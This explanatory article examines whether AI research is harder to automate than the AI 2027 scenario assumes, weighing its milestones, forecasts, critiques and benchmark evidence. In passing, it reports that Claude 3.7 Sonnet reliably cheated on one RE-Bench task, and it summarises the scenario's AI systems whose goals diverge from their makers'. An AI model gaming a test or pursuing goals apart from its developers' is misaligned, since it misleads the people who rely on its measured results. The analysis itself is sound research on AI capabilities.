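# Objections that AI research is harder to automate than AI 2027 assumes

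## What does AI 2027 say will happen to AI research?

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems first take over the coding in AI research, then the research itself, and by the end of 2027 far outperform the best humans at every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, published it on 3 April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked at OpenAI until 2024. He wrote it with Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who handled the forecasts of computing power and security; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging. Two of its technical supplements contain the argument about research: a timelines forecast of when AI could take over coding, and a takeoff forecast of how fast things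 would move after that.

The year in the title was the authors' single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median estimates were somewhat later, according to a note they added to AI 2027 after publication. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, and said that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing.

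AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that represents the leading American lab. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 writes code well enough that the company improves its algorithms 50% faster than it would without AI help. Agent-2, in January 2027, is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and implementing experiments, but only as good as a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist at deciding what to study. Every researcher now manages a team of AIs. In March, Agent-3 fully automates coding. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. The company uses this labour to build training exercises for the skills Agent-3 lacks, such as research judgement and large-scale coordination. By June most of the human staff can no longer usefully contribute, although removing them all would still slow research by half. Agent-4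 arrives by September. A single copy is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies together make about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. The rest of the scenario (a race with China, AI systems whose goals diverge from their makers', two alternative endings) follows from that acceleration.

### The milestones

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) split the work of improving AI software into two activities. Experiment selection means coming up with ideas for experiments, ranking them and interpreting the results. Experiment implementation means coding, running and monitoring the experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected implementation to be automated sooner, because examples of code are plentiful and code is easier to check than a choice of experiment.

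The superhuman coder (SC), the scenario's first milestone, covers only implementation. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) require that a company be able to run 30 times as many AI agents (programs that carry out a task on their own over many steps) as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. Each agent must, on average, finish the coding tasks involved in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. For example, a company with 200 research engineers would have 6,000 agents, and a job that took its best engineer 30 hours would take an agent one hour. Speed is measured by the time to a finished task, so the agents need not write or "think" 30 times faster. They must also be able to do the coding in any specialism that the company's researchers work in. The 5% is roughly the share of computing power that Lifland and Jurkovic expected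 companies to use for such agents by then.

This is a demanding standard. Lifland described it as a trade in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). On one side is the SC. On the other is a staff made up of 30 copies of every human coder, each working 30 times faster, with no AI to help them. An AI system meets the definition when the company would be indifferent between the two. (In later forecasts the authors switched to a somewhat weaker milestone, the automated coder.)

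An SC need not be good at choosing experiments. AI researchers call that skill research taste, and it includes knowing what to study next, which experiments deserve computing time, and what the results mean. But Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the first SC would have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a frontier AI company. The takeoff forecast, which Lifland also co-wrote, uses the 25th percentile instead. Both figures are guesses about how much judgement comes with coding skill, and much of the later dispute is about that.

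Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) as an AI system that can do all the work of the best human AI researcher, again 30 times faster and with 30 times as many agents, and with enough range to match other top researchers whose strengths differ. Coding is part of that work, so an SAR is always an SC too. The two could arrive together if coding were the last skill missing. They gave about a 15% chance that the first SC would already be an SAR or very close to one.

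The next step is the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), which is vastly better than any human at AI research. It outperforms the best researcher at a leading company by the square of the ratio between that researcher and the company's median one. If the best researcher is three times as good as the median, the SIAR is nine times as good as the best. The last step is artificial superintelligence (ASI), which has a comparable lead over the best professionals in every cognitive field, including AI research.

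### The progress multiplier

AI 2027 dates these milestones by estimating how much each system would speed up the research leading to the next. It measures this speedup with the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than it would without. At a multiplier of 5, a company makes as much progress in one week as it would in five weeks without AI help.

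The multiplier accounts for everything that takes time in research, including waiting for experiments to run, so it rises far less than coding speed does. Agent-3's enormous workforce gives OpenBrain a multiplier of only 4. The multiplier also excludes progress from using more chips, which AI 2027 estimates at about half of the total. So when the multiplier reaches 10 in the story, overall AI progress is only about five times faster than normal.

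A high multiplier doesn't guarantee endless progress, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. AI 2027 gives the example of a training cost that human researchers would halve every year. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before levelling off.

Jurkovic estimated that the multiplier would be 5.5 when an SC arrives, with an 80% range of 2 to 20. Lifland estimated 8.5, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 40. Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 5, then moved on to the later milestones. The table lists their estimates beside the scenario's dates. The last column gives their median guess of how long the next step would take if humans did all the software research, with no AI help or extra computing power.

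| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Progress multiplier | Humans-only time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years, if the SC is not already an SAR |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | December 2027 | 2,000 | |

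Given these numbers, AI 2027's timeline requires AI to automate coding soon (the SC) and then research judgement within months (the SAR). Suppose the SC arrived on schedule but the multiplier then stayed at 5. The four years of human work needed to reach an SAR would take about ten months, which would delay the scenario but leave it largely intact. But the next 19 years of work would still take nearly four, and the 95 after that another 19, so superintelligence would arrive around mid-century. In AI 2027's simulation, the multiplier instead climbs steadily from one milestone's value to the next, and the median wait is 0.3 years from SC to SAR and another 0.3 years from SAR to SIAR.

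The inputs are not very solid, as the authors acknowledge. The multipliers are based on their own reasoning and on small surveys, including one of eight current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The 80% range for the humans-only time from SAR to SIAR is 2.3 to 380 years. In a December 2025 disclaimer, the authors concede that the takeoff forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, and say there is too little evidence to avoid this.

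The four-year estimate for the gap between SC and SAR combines several cases. In the mildest, engineers only have to build new training exercises for the missing skills, which takes little computing power and which humans could do in about two years. AI 2027 puts 30% on a harder case, in which closing the gap is a scientific problem that requires new methods, partly because a computer can check whether code passes its tests far more easily than whether research contributes to its field. It guesses that humans would need around five years to solve that problem. It also argues that most barriers capable of blocking an SAR in 2027 would have blocked the SC as well, so if the SC arrives early, the SAR will probably follow soon. Someone who thinks coding is unusually well suited to current training methods has little reason to accept that inference.

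### How researchers measure AI at work

Much of the evidence on both sides comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Its researchers introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They paid skilled people to complete a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long each task took. Then they gave the same tasks to AI agents and fitted a curve showing how an agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. When AI 2027 came out, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, had a 50% time horizon of around 50 minutes, but an 80% time horizon of only about 15 minutes.

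A time horizon describes how hard a task is, in human working time, though people often misread it as how long an AI can run by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, the agent always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so they are closer to those of a freelancer on the first day than to those of someone who knows the code.

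Horizons have grown quickly since. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. By then METR was running short of tasks hard enough to tell the best models apart, and by May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November 2026 METR released an updated version of its test with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

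RE-Bench, also from METR, is a smaller set of tasks taken from AI research engineering, such as writing a script to train a model or making existing code run faster. A program scores each attempt, and human experts have tried the tasks for up to eight hours, so AI scores can be compared with theirs. One of the two methods in the timelines forecast estimates when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, then adds time for everything the benchmark leaves out.

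Nearly all of these tasks are verifiable, meaning that a computer can easily check the result, for instance by running tests on code. Verifiability matters for training as well as measurement. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a good score, so there must be a way to score each attempt. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this method has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to see, as in choosing a research direction.

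Uplift is the factor by which AI help speeds up a person's or a team's work. A programmer who finishes in one day what used to take two has an uplift of 2. The progress multiplier is the same idea applied to a whole company's software research. It can be small even when individual coders have a large uplift.

Critics question several steps in the scenario's path from automating coding to automating research. They argue that real research involves vague goals, missing feedback and changing environments, so success on tidy benchmark tasks may not carry over to it. An AI that completes a task 50% or even 80% of the time may be too unreliable to replace an engineer. AI's research taste may lag well behind its coding, leaving people to decide what the agents should work on. Many research skills leave few records to learn from and give slow feedback, so the training that produced strong coders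 may not produce strong researchers. Even unlimited fast coding may speed up research only modestly while the rest of the work stays slow.

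## How did the authors get from benchmark scores to a superhuman coder?

Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods to forecast when a leading company would have a superhuman coder (SC). In one, they extended METR's time-horizon trend until AI could handle tasks as long as the hardest coding projects at an AI company. In the other, they estimated when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, then added time for seven gaps between that benchmark and real work. Critics who say research is messier than benchmarks are mostly disputing the size of those gaps.

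Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who was then at Harvard and a part-time intern at METR, each chose their own numbers. They also asked professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch to estimate the gaps.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

The time-horizon method starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.5 months, a compromise between the 7 months METR had measured for 2019 to 2025 and the 3.5 months since 2024.

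They were much less sure how long the horizon had to be. Jurkovic thought an AI that could do tasks that take people about a month and a half on METR's test would be an SC. Lifland's estimate was ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. He thought six months would be enough on real coding work, timed against the best humans. He set the bar much higher on METR's scale because METR's tasks leave out difficulties of real projects and the people METR timed were less expert than a top company's engineers.

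At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, AI would reach Jurkovic's threshold after about ten doublings, near the end of 2028, and Lifland's after about 16, in 2031. Both forecasters still got a median of 2027 because their simulations allowed doubling times to shrink and AI to speed up its own development. They added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models in-house than they have released.

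This method's weakness is that it relies on one number, the required horizon, to account for everything METR's tasks leave out. Lifland put significantly more weight on the benchmarks-and-gaps method because it estimates those factors separately.

### Saturating RE-Bench

METR's paper *RE-Bench* reports 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts at the benchmark's seven tasks. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 means matching a strong reference solution. The median human score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. In April 2025 the best AI score was about 0.6, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet using best-of-K, in which the AI makes several attempts and the scoring program picks the best one.

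Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks, dropping one that a model could solve by luck and another on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated. They counted the benchmark as saturated at a score of 1.5, which beats about 95% of the human attempts and is roughly what they thought the best human would average. To estimate when models would reach that score, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the record scores over time, assuming that scores would level off at around 2. The curve reached 1.5 in 2026.

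The forecasters then picked their own dates, using the curve only as a guide. Jurkovic's 80% range was August 2025 to November 2026. Lifland and FutureSearch both gave an 80% range of September 2025 to January 2031.

Later results suggest that 2026 was a reasonable guess. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, which tabulates METR's published test runs, lists a success rate of 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. But METR bases its pass mark on the average human score, which is well below 1.5, so a 97% success rate means that the model nearly always matches a typical expert. It does not show whether the model matches the best one.

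An AI that saturates RE-Bench is still far from a superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic expected it to need substantial supervision on real eight-hour tasks, though it would sometimes work for hours almost alone. A typical RE-Bench solution changes about 250 lines of code, in files totalling about 500 lines. Engineers at AI companies work on codebases a thousand times larger.

### The seven gaps

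For each gap, Lifland and Jurkovic defined a milestone that an AI would reach by crossing it. Each milestone includes the ones before it. For example, an AI that works without feedback must do so on the large codebases of the previous milestone. Each forecaster then estimated how many months it would take to get from one milestone to the next at 2024's pace of progress. The FutureSearch column combines the estimates of two people.

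| Gap | What the AI must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Finish coding projects that take a human about a month, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Change over 20,000 lines of code in files totalling over 500,000 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, with no tests provided | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
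| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | Work on the actual projects of AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many agents as there are engineers, each 30 times faster | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Anything else an SC needs | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum of medians, in months** | | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

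Only the time-horizon and cost gaps rest on much data. For the time-horizon gap, Lifland guessed that an AI that had just saturated RE-Bench would succeed 60% of the time on eight-hour tasks. METR had found that horizons shrink about fivefold when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%, so he put the AI's 80% horizon at about two and a half hours. The forecasters' range for the horizon it needed has a midpoint of about 90 hours, or a little over two working weeks. Reaching that would take five doublings, or 15 months at three months per doubling. The simulated medians of 18 and 16 months are slightly higher.

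The sums in the last row are only a rough guide, because each estimate has a long tail. Lifland's median for working without feedback is 6 months, but his 80% range is 0.8 to 45 months, so he gave a one-in-ten chance that this gap alone would take longer than all seven of his medians combined. The mean of his distribution is about 21 months, more than three times the median. When you add several such estimates, one or two are likely to come out long, so the median total is usually higher than the sum of the medians.

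The gaps are also likely to be long or short together, since an AI that struggles with vague instructions may struggle with huge codebases too. The simulation therefore draws the gap sizes with a correlation of 0.7. The correlation brings the typical total closer to the simple sum, but also makes a very long total more likely.

### From months of progress to a date

Lifland's range for when AI would saturate RE-Bench implies a median around the end of 2026. Adding 42.5 months gives the middle of 2030, but his median for the superhuman coder under this method was December 2028. His date was earlier because he assumed that AI would speed up progress along the way.

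By the time AI saturates RE-Bench, it makes algorithmic progress 5% to 60% faster than in 2024. The speedup then grows exponentially as the AI crosses the gaps, until it reaches each forecaster's progress multiplier for the superhuman coder (8.5 for Lifland, 5.5 for Jurkovic). AI doesn't speed up the half of progress that comes from computing power, so overall progress is only about 4.75 times faster even when Lifland's multiplier reaches 8.5.

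With all these inputs at their medians, Lifland's 42.5 months of progress take about 22 calendar months, and Jurkovic's 32.6 take about 19. Lifland's 22 months run from the end of 2026 to autumn 2028, close to his simulated median. The last gaps shrink most, because by then AI is assumed to be doing much of the work. Anyone who doubts that partly automated coding speeds up research this much would expect a later date, even if they accept every gap in the table.

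Lifland later found a mistake in this step. He told Filan, the host of AXRP, that the simulation assumed that if an AI doubled the pace of research, software would also improve twice as fast, even as the easy discoveries ran out. Correcting this in May 2025 pushed his benchmarks-and-gaps median back by about eight months.

The table below gives the original medians, with 80% ranges in brackets. The last row gives each forecaster's overall judgement, which also accounts for factors the models leave out, such as geopolitics and the economy.

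| April 2025 forecast of the SC | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | no forecast |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps method | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall judgement | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

### Why FutureSearch expected a longer wait

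Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch explained the disagreement in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027: not so fast* (2025). He endorsed the benchmarks-and-gaps method and roughly accepted the date for saturating RE-Bench. FutureSearch even had the shortest estimate for the time-horizon gap. But its estimates for the other six gaps add up to 61.9 months, compared with 24.5 for Lifland and 16.6 for Jurkovic. So the forecasters mostly agreed about how quickly AI would learn to do longer benchmark-style tasks, but disagreed about how long it would take to learn the rest of an engineer's work.

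They disagreed most about how well AIs would work without feedback, which Schwarz called the biggest crux. Lifland's intuition was that an AI able to finish a month-long project with tests would not find it much harder to finish one without them, since long projects already contain many vague subtasks. But he also admitted that benchmark progress had repeatedly surprised him, while its effect on real work was smaller than he expected. He wrote that AIs may do well on checkable tasks by trying many things and seeing what works, a method that doesn't help without feedback.

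His estimate of 6 months comes from a series of guesses. He guessed that removing best-of-K and other feedback during the task would set AI back by 1 to 18 months. He thought this covered only 5% to 50% of the distance to tasks that are really hard to evaluate, so he multiplied it by 2 to 10. He then reduced the result to 10–50% of its size, because an AI that had crossed the earlier gaps would already have learned to cope with a good deal of poor feedback. He had OpenAI's o3-mini combine the ranges, which gave 0.8 to 45 months.

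Jurkovic's median of 3 months is harder to justify from his own reasoning. He thought that best-of-K was worth 4 to 8 months of progress and made up about a third of the gap, which puts the whole gap at 12 to 24 months. Halving that for skills already learned leaves 6 to 12 months. As a check, he looked at how far AI lagged on the messier tasks in METR's test, which was 15 months for tasks under an hour and 7 months for longer ones. His median is lower than all of these figures. He said he went lower because training on easily checked tasks might carry over to other work.

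FutureSearch's forecasters pointed out that AI agents on RE-Bench ran the scoring program 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts ran it about 3 times. Much of the agents' success came from adjusting the starting settings and checking the score again. An engineer at a company also has to weigh the wishes of dozens of people, which are often unclear and keep changing. The forecasters expected AI to need a good memory for that.

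Schwarz also argued that if a software task takes a person six months, and people need that long to produce an example or check an AI's attempt, then developing an AI that can do it will probably take at least six months. A company could run many such projects at once, but it would still have to wait for the first results. The argument fails if AIs can learn the necessary skills on short tasks and apply them to long ones, as Lifland and Jurkovic expected. Schwarz's disagreement with them about feedback is therefore largely about how well training generalises.

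The dispute over large codebases is similar. In METR's tasks, the amount of code grows in proportion to the time a human needs, so Lifland treated code size as another trend to extend. He judged the jump to 500,000 lines to be worth about two doublings, or 6 months, then halved this because nothing else about the task would get harder. Jurkovic agreed. FutureSearch thought a 20,000-line change to a huge codebase was a different kind of task from the small ones in the data. An AI might have to understand a million lines to find the few that matter, and fixing a bug in old code may be harder than writing new code of the same length. Companies might also have to create artificial examples of good large changes for training, which FutureSearch expected to be slow.

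The forecasters looked at the same price history but disagreed about how fast costs would keep falling. The research group Epoch had found that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling about 50-fold a year. At that rate, a 30-fold drop takes about 10 months. Schwarz expected the decline to slow to about tenfold a year, so the same drop would take about 18 months. His main candidate for an unforeseen difficulty was teamwork among AI agents. Even when a human has set the goal, such as making code run faster on a chip, the agents must choose an approach, divide the work and combine the results.

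FutureSearch's case is strongest on feedback. Its forecasters identified a specific aid that agents were relying on, and Jurkovic's own calculation supports a larger number than the one he chose. But their median of 18.3 months is also a judgement, and its 80% range of 1.7 to 58 months includes both of the other medians.

### Do new gaps keep appearing?

A more basic objection is that nobody knows the full list of gaps. Randaly (2025), in *Comments on "AI 2027"*, a LessWrong post published about a week after the scenario, argued that this way of forecasting AI has a poor record because people are bad at working out in advance which abilities a job requires. Once AI acquires the abilities they thought of, they notice others that it still lacks. Randaly saw no particular reason to prefer these seven gaps, and noted that the list leaves out the ability to come up with new ideas, which critics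 of language models most often say is missing.

Lifland replied in the comments that a superhuman coder (SC) hardly needs that ability, that AIs already have some of it, and that it may not lag much behind their other skills. The SC's definition supports his first point, but the next milestone does require new ideas, so the problem still arises there.

He conceded more on the track record, agreeing that forecasters should learn from cases like chess, which people once thought a machine could master only with general intelligence. But he wrote that with earlier benchmarks, it was generally clearer that solving them would leave AI nowhere near superhuman coding. RE-Bench is closer to the real job.

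The forecast does allow time for surprises in the row for other gaps, which makes up 13% of Lifland's sum, 9% of Jurkovic's and 20% of FutureSearch's. If Randaly is right about the history, Lifland's and Jurkovic's shares look small, especially as neither gave reasons for them. The milestones are specific enough to test in principle, but when the forecast came out, no benchmark could show whether an AI had reached them. Still, the objection includes no estimate of how large the missing gaps are. It is a reason for later and less certain dates, and Lifland's 80% range already extended past 2050.

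Randaly also thought that the forecast underrated the feedback gap by treating best-of-K as half of the difficulty. This is a misreading, since half was the top of Lifland's range and Jurkovic's figure was a third. Randaly is more convincing on the broader point that some work may be impossible to turn into a benchmark, because it depends on local knowledge and on judgement that people can't write down. Lifland had raised the same worry about his own estimate, saying he might be underrating work that is hard even to describe as tasks.

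In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the forecast's models. Most of it is about the time-horizon method, but parts apply to the gaps. One complaint was that the RE-Bench step served no purpose, because the forecasters replaced the fitted curve with their own dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), Lifland and Kokotajlo basically agreed and blamed time pressure, but they defended adjusting a curve by judgement.

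Another complaint was that Lifland's estimate for large codebases was inconsistent with the rest of his model. He used a doubling time of about three months for that gap, the same as his median for when RE-Bench is saturated, about five doublings earlier. In simulations where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the doubling time would have fallen below two months by then. The AI Futures Project replied that this might be true. Correcting it would shorten the gap by only about a month, so the superhuman coder would arrive slightly sooner.

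A coding error that titotal found mattered more. Halfway through the time-horizon simulation, it had AI speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 3.1, instead of the 1.9 Lifland intended. Fixing it made the time-horizon method's median nine months later. The gaps forecast uses the same kind of speedup, and with the intended formula, Lifland's 42.5 months of progress would take about 26 calendar months instead of 22. The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for the corrections.

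Its next model has no RE-Bench step and uses a single optional gap instead of seven. Someone still has to choose the size of that gap. In his 2026 interview with Filan, Lifland said that people "disagree wildly" about how capable an AI must be to automate coding, and that forecasts will depend on intuition until people agree on which trend to extend and what each point on it means.

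## Does success on benchmarks carry over to messy, loosely specified work?

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, require little background knowledge and are scored automatically. An engineer at an AI company may instead get a one-line request about a codebase that many people have been changing for years. No program can fully score the result, and colleagues will judge it partly by unwritten standards. Critics argue that success on METR's tasks is therefore weak evidence that AI can do the engineer's job.

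The objection could mean that AI does worse on messy work than on tidy work of the same length, or that it is also improving more slowly on messy work. Slower improvement would matter far more to AI 2027. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), METR's time-horizon paper, gives an example. OpenAI's o1 had a 50% time horizon of 39 minutes. At the past rate of doubling, AI would reach one working month about 4.8 years after o1's release. If the horizon on real work were half as long, that date would slip by only 0.6 years. If horizons took twice as long to double, it would slip by another 4.8 years.

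### How METR measured messiness

Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make real work harder than a typical benchmark task. These include mistakes that the agent cannot undo, surroundings that change while it works, no way to check its answer along the way, and instructions that leave out part of what counts as success. Two contractors and a researcher gave each task one point for every feature it had.

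METR's tasks were quite tidy, with an average messiness score of 3.2 out of 16 and none above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length alone would predict. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, and messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not. If that trend continued, agents' success rate would be almost 50 percentage points lower on even the tidiest research paper than on an average METR task of the same length. This is only a rough estimate, since no task in the data was that messy.

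The trend was more favorable to AI 2027. When Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a messier and a less messy group, success on tasks under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025, and they found no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks. This supports the milder version of the objection, that AI does worse on messy work but improves at a similar pace. However, even the messier tasks were tidy compared with real research. Kwa and colleagues also chose features they expected to trouble models of the time, so the messiness scores may exaggerate the effect of messiness and predict later models' failures less well.

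One experiment suggests that people are not very good at guessing what AI will find messy. The task was to find a fact in a report stored among many other files. Kwa and colleagues replaced the folder names with random numbers, gave the files meaningless names and removed a hint about which report to look for. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for those exact words, found nothing because the report had a slightly different name, and guessed. Without the hint, it searched more widely.

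In the timelines forecast by Lifland and Jurkovic, Jurkovic used METR's split of tasks into messier and tidier groups to estimate how far AI lags on messy work. He took the best success rate on the messier tasks and looked up when AI had first passed that rate on the tidier ones. For tasks under an hour, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about 60% on the messier group in February 2025, 15 months after a version of GPT-4 had passed that level on the tidier group. For longer tasks, o1 reached about 10% on the messier group in December 2024, 7 months after GPT-4o had passed that level on the tidier group.

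Jurkovic thought the longer tasks were more representative of the work in question, which favours the smaller figure. But 10% is so close to zero that a few lucky successes could have moved the date by months. Both figures also compare tidy tasks with moderately messy ones, so they probably understate the lag on an engineer's messiest work. Lifland and Jurkovic had not had time to explore messiness and recommended that later forecasts make more use of it.

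### Knowing the codebase

Much of an experienced engineer's advantage comes from already knowing the code. Kwa and colleagues studied this using five issues (requests to fix or add something) from one of METR's own codebases. A developer responds to an issue with a pull request, a proposed change that the code's maintainers review before merging.

Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's staff on the issues that both groups tried. The success rates of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 were about what the contractors' times would predict, and lower than the staff's times would predict. One issue required writing simple comments in ten files. Staff did it in five minutes, a contractor needed 93, and the models failed in all of about 30 attempts. The contractors often lacked knowledge of the codebase's tools. The models had that knowledge but handled the wider context poorly.

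This is a tiny sample with models from 2024. But if the ratio holds more widely, a one-hour time horizon corresponds to only 3 to 12 minutes of work by someone who knows the code. Lifland partly allowed for this by requiring such a long horizon on METR's scale.

### Code that passes its tests

In two later studies, METR examined whether code that passes automatic tests is good enough to use. Its *Research Update* (August 2025) covers 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Human maintainers had taken 20 minutes to four hours on each issue, and 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same issues without seeing the tests the human authors had written. It passed all the tests in 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points).

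METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand, including four that had passed the tests. None was ready to merge. The researchers looked for five faults: failure to do the main job, too few tests, poor documentation, formatting errors, and other quality problems, such as code that was hard to read. Every pull request had at least three of these faults. All four that had passed the tests included too few tests of their own, and three had poor documentation.

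The 38% pass rate is roughly what would be expected from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour time horizon, so the programming was not unusually hard. The agent's faults were mainly in the rest of the work. These faults were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed, although four successes are too few to be sure. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each pull request that passed, about a third of the average time to resolve an issue from scratch.

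The study used one model in a simple setup, and METR's own staff did the judging. The two projects also have hundreds of contributors and strict standards that a small team's private code might not have to meet.

METR (2026) ran a larger study with maintainers as judges. It used SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. As OpenAI explains, the model sees only the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix. It passes if its change satisfies all of the hidden tests.

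Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, covering 95 of the issues. The changes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and did not tell the reviewers which changes were AI-written. The reviewers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. A model that had 34% of its changes accepted would therefore score 50%.

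Even with this correction, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores. METR concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass the tests. It also converted both sets of results into 50% time horizons.

| Model | Time horizon judged by tests | Time horizon judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
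| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

METR estimates that the overstatement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is roughly sevenfold. The individual figures are uncertain because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length and METR had to extrapolate beyond them.

It is unclear from the study whether the gap was growing. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference could be due to chance. When METR leaves out GPT-5, which did not lead the benchmark when it came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a much larger margin of error. In one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

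The reasons for rejection do show some progress. Claude Opus 4's code was accepted barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of its failures were less serious. It often passed tests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code would have failed, and was rejected only for its quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality.

These results don't set a fixed limit on what the models could do, because each agent had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally revise a change after comments from reviewers. METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the problems. On the other hand, the reviewers ignored missing tests, a fault in every passing change in the 2025 study. The changes were also small, with the human versions averaging about 17 lines, while AI 2027's milestones require 20,000-line changes. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September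 2025, so the study doesn't show how large the gap is for the models of late 2026.

Automatic tests can also underrate AI. OpenAI notes that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. METR had maintainers review 31 AI-written changes that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a valid change for only one of the 27 issues involved. At least in this sample, the tests made the models look better than they were.

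### Paid projects and an employee's own tasks

The more recent *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has no automatic scoring. It contains 240 computer-based projects that professionals had completed, including game development, architecture, product design and data analysis. Most of these professionals were freelancers who sold the researchers samples of their past work. Half of the projects took a person more than 11.5 hours.

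An agent receives the original brief and files and produces what the client asked for. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could meet every item and still fall below professional standards. Their evaluators instead judge each project as a whole, and agree with one another more than 94% of the time.

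In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By November 2026 the best score was 41.3%, achieved by Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's product page for the model, *Claude Fable 5.2*. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 17.9%, so a single new version raised the score by 23 percentage points. Fable 5.2 also gained 17 and 14 points on the two coding benchmarks Anthropic lists.

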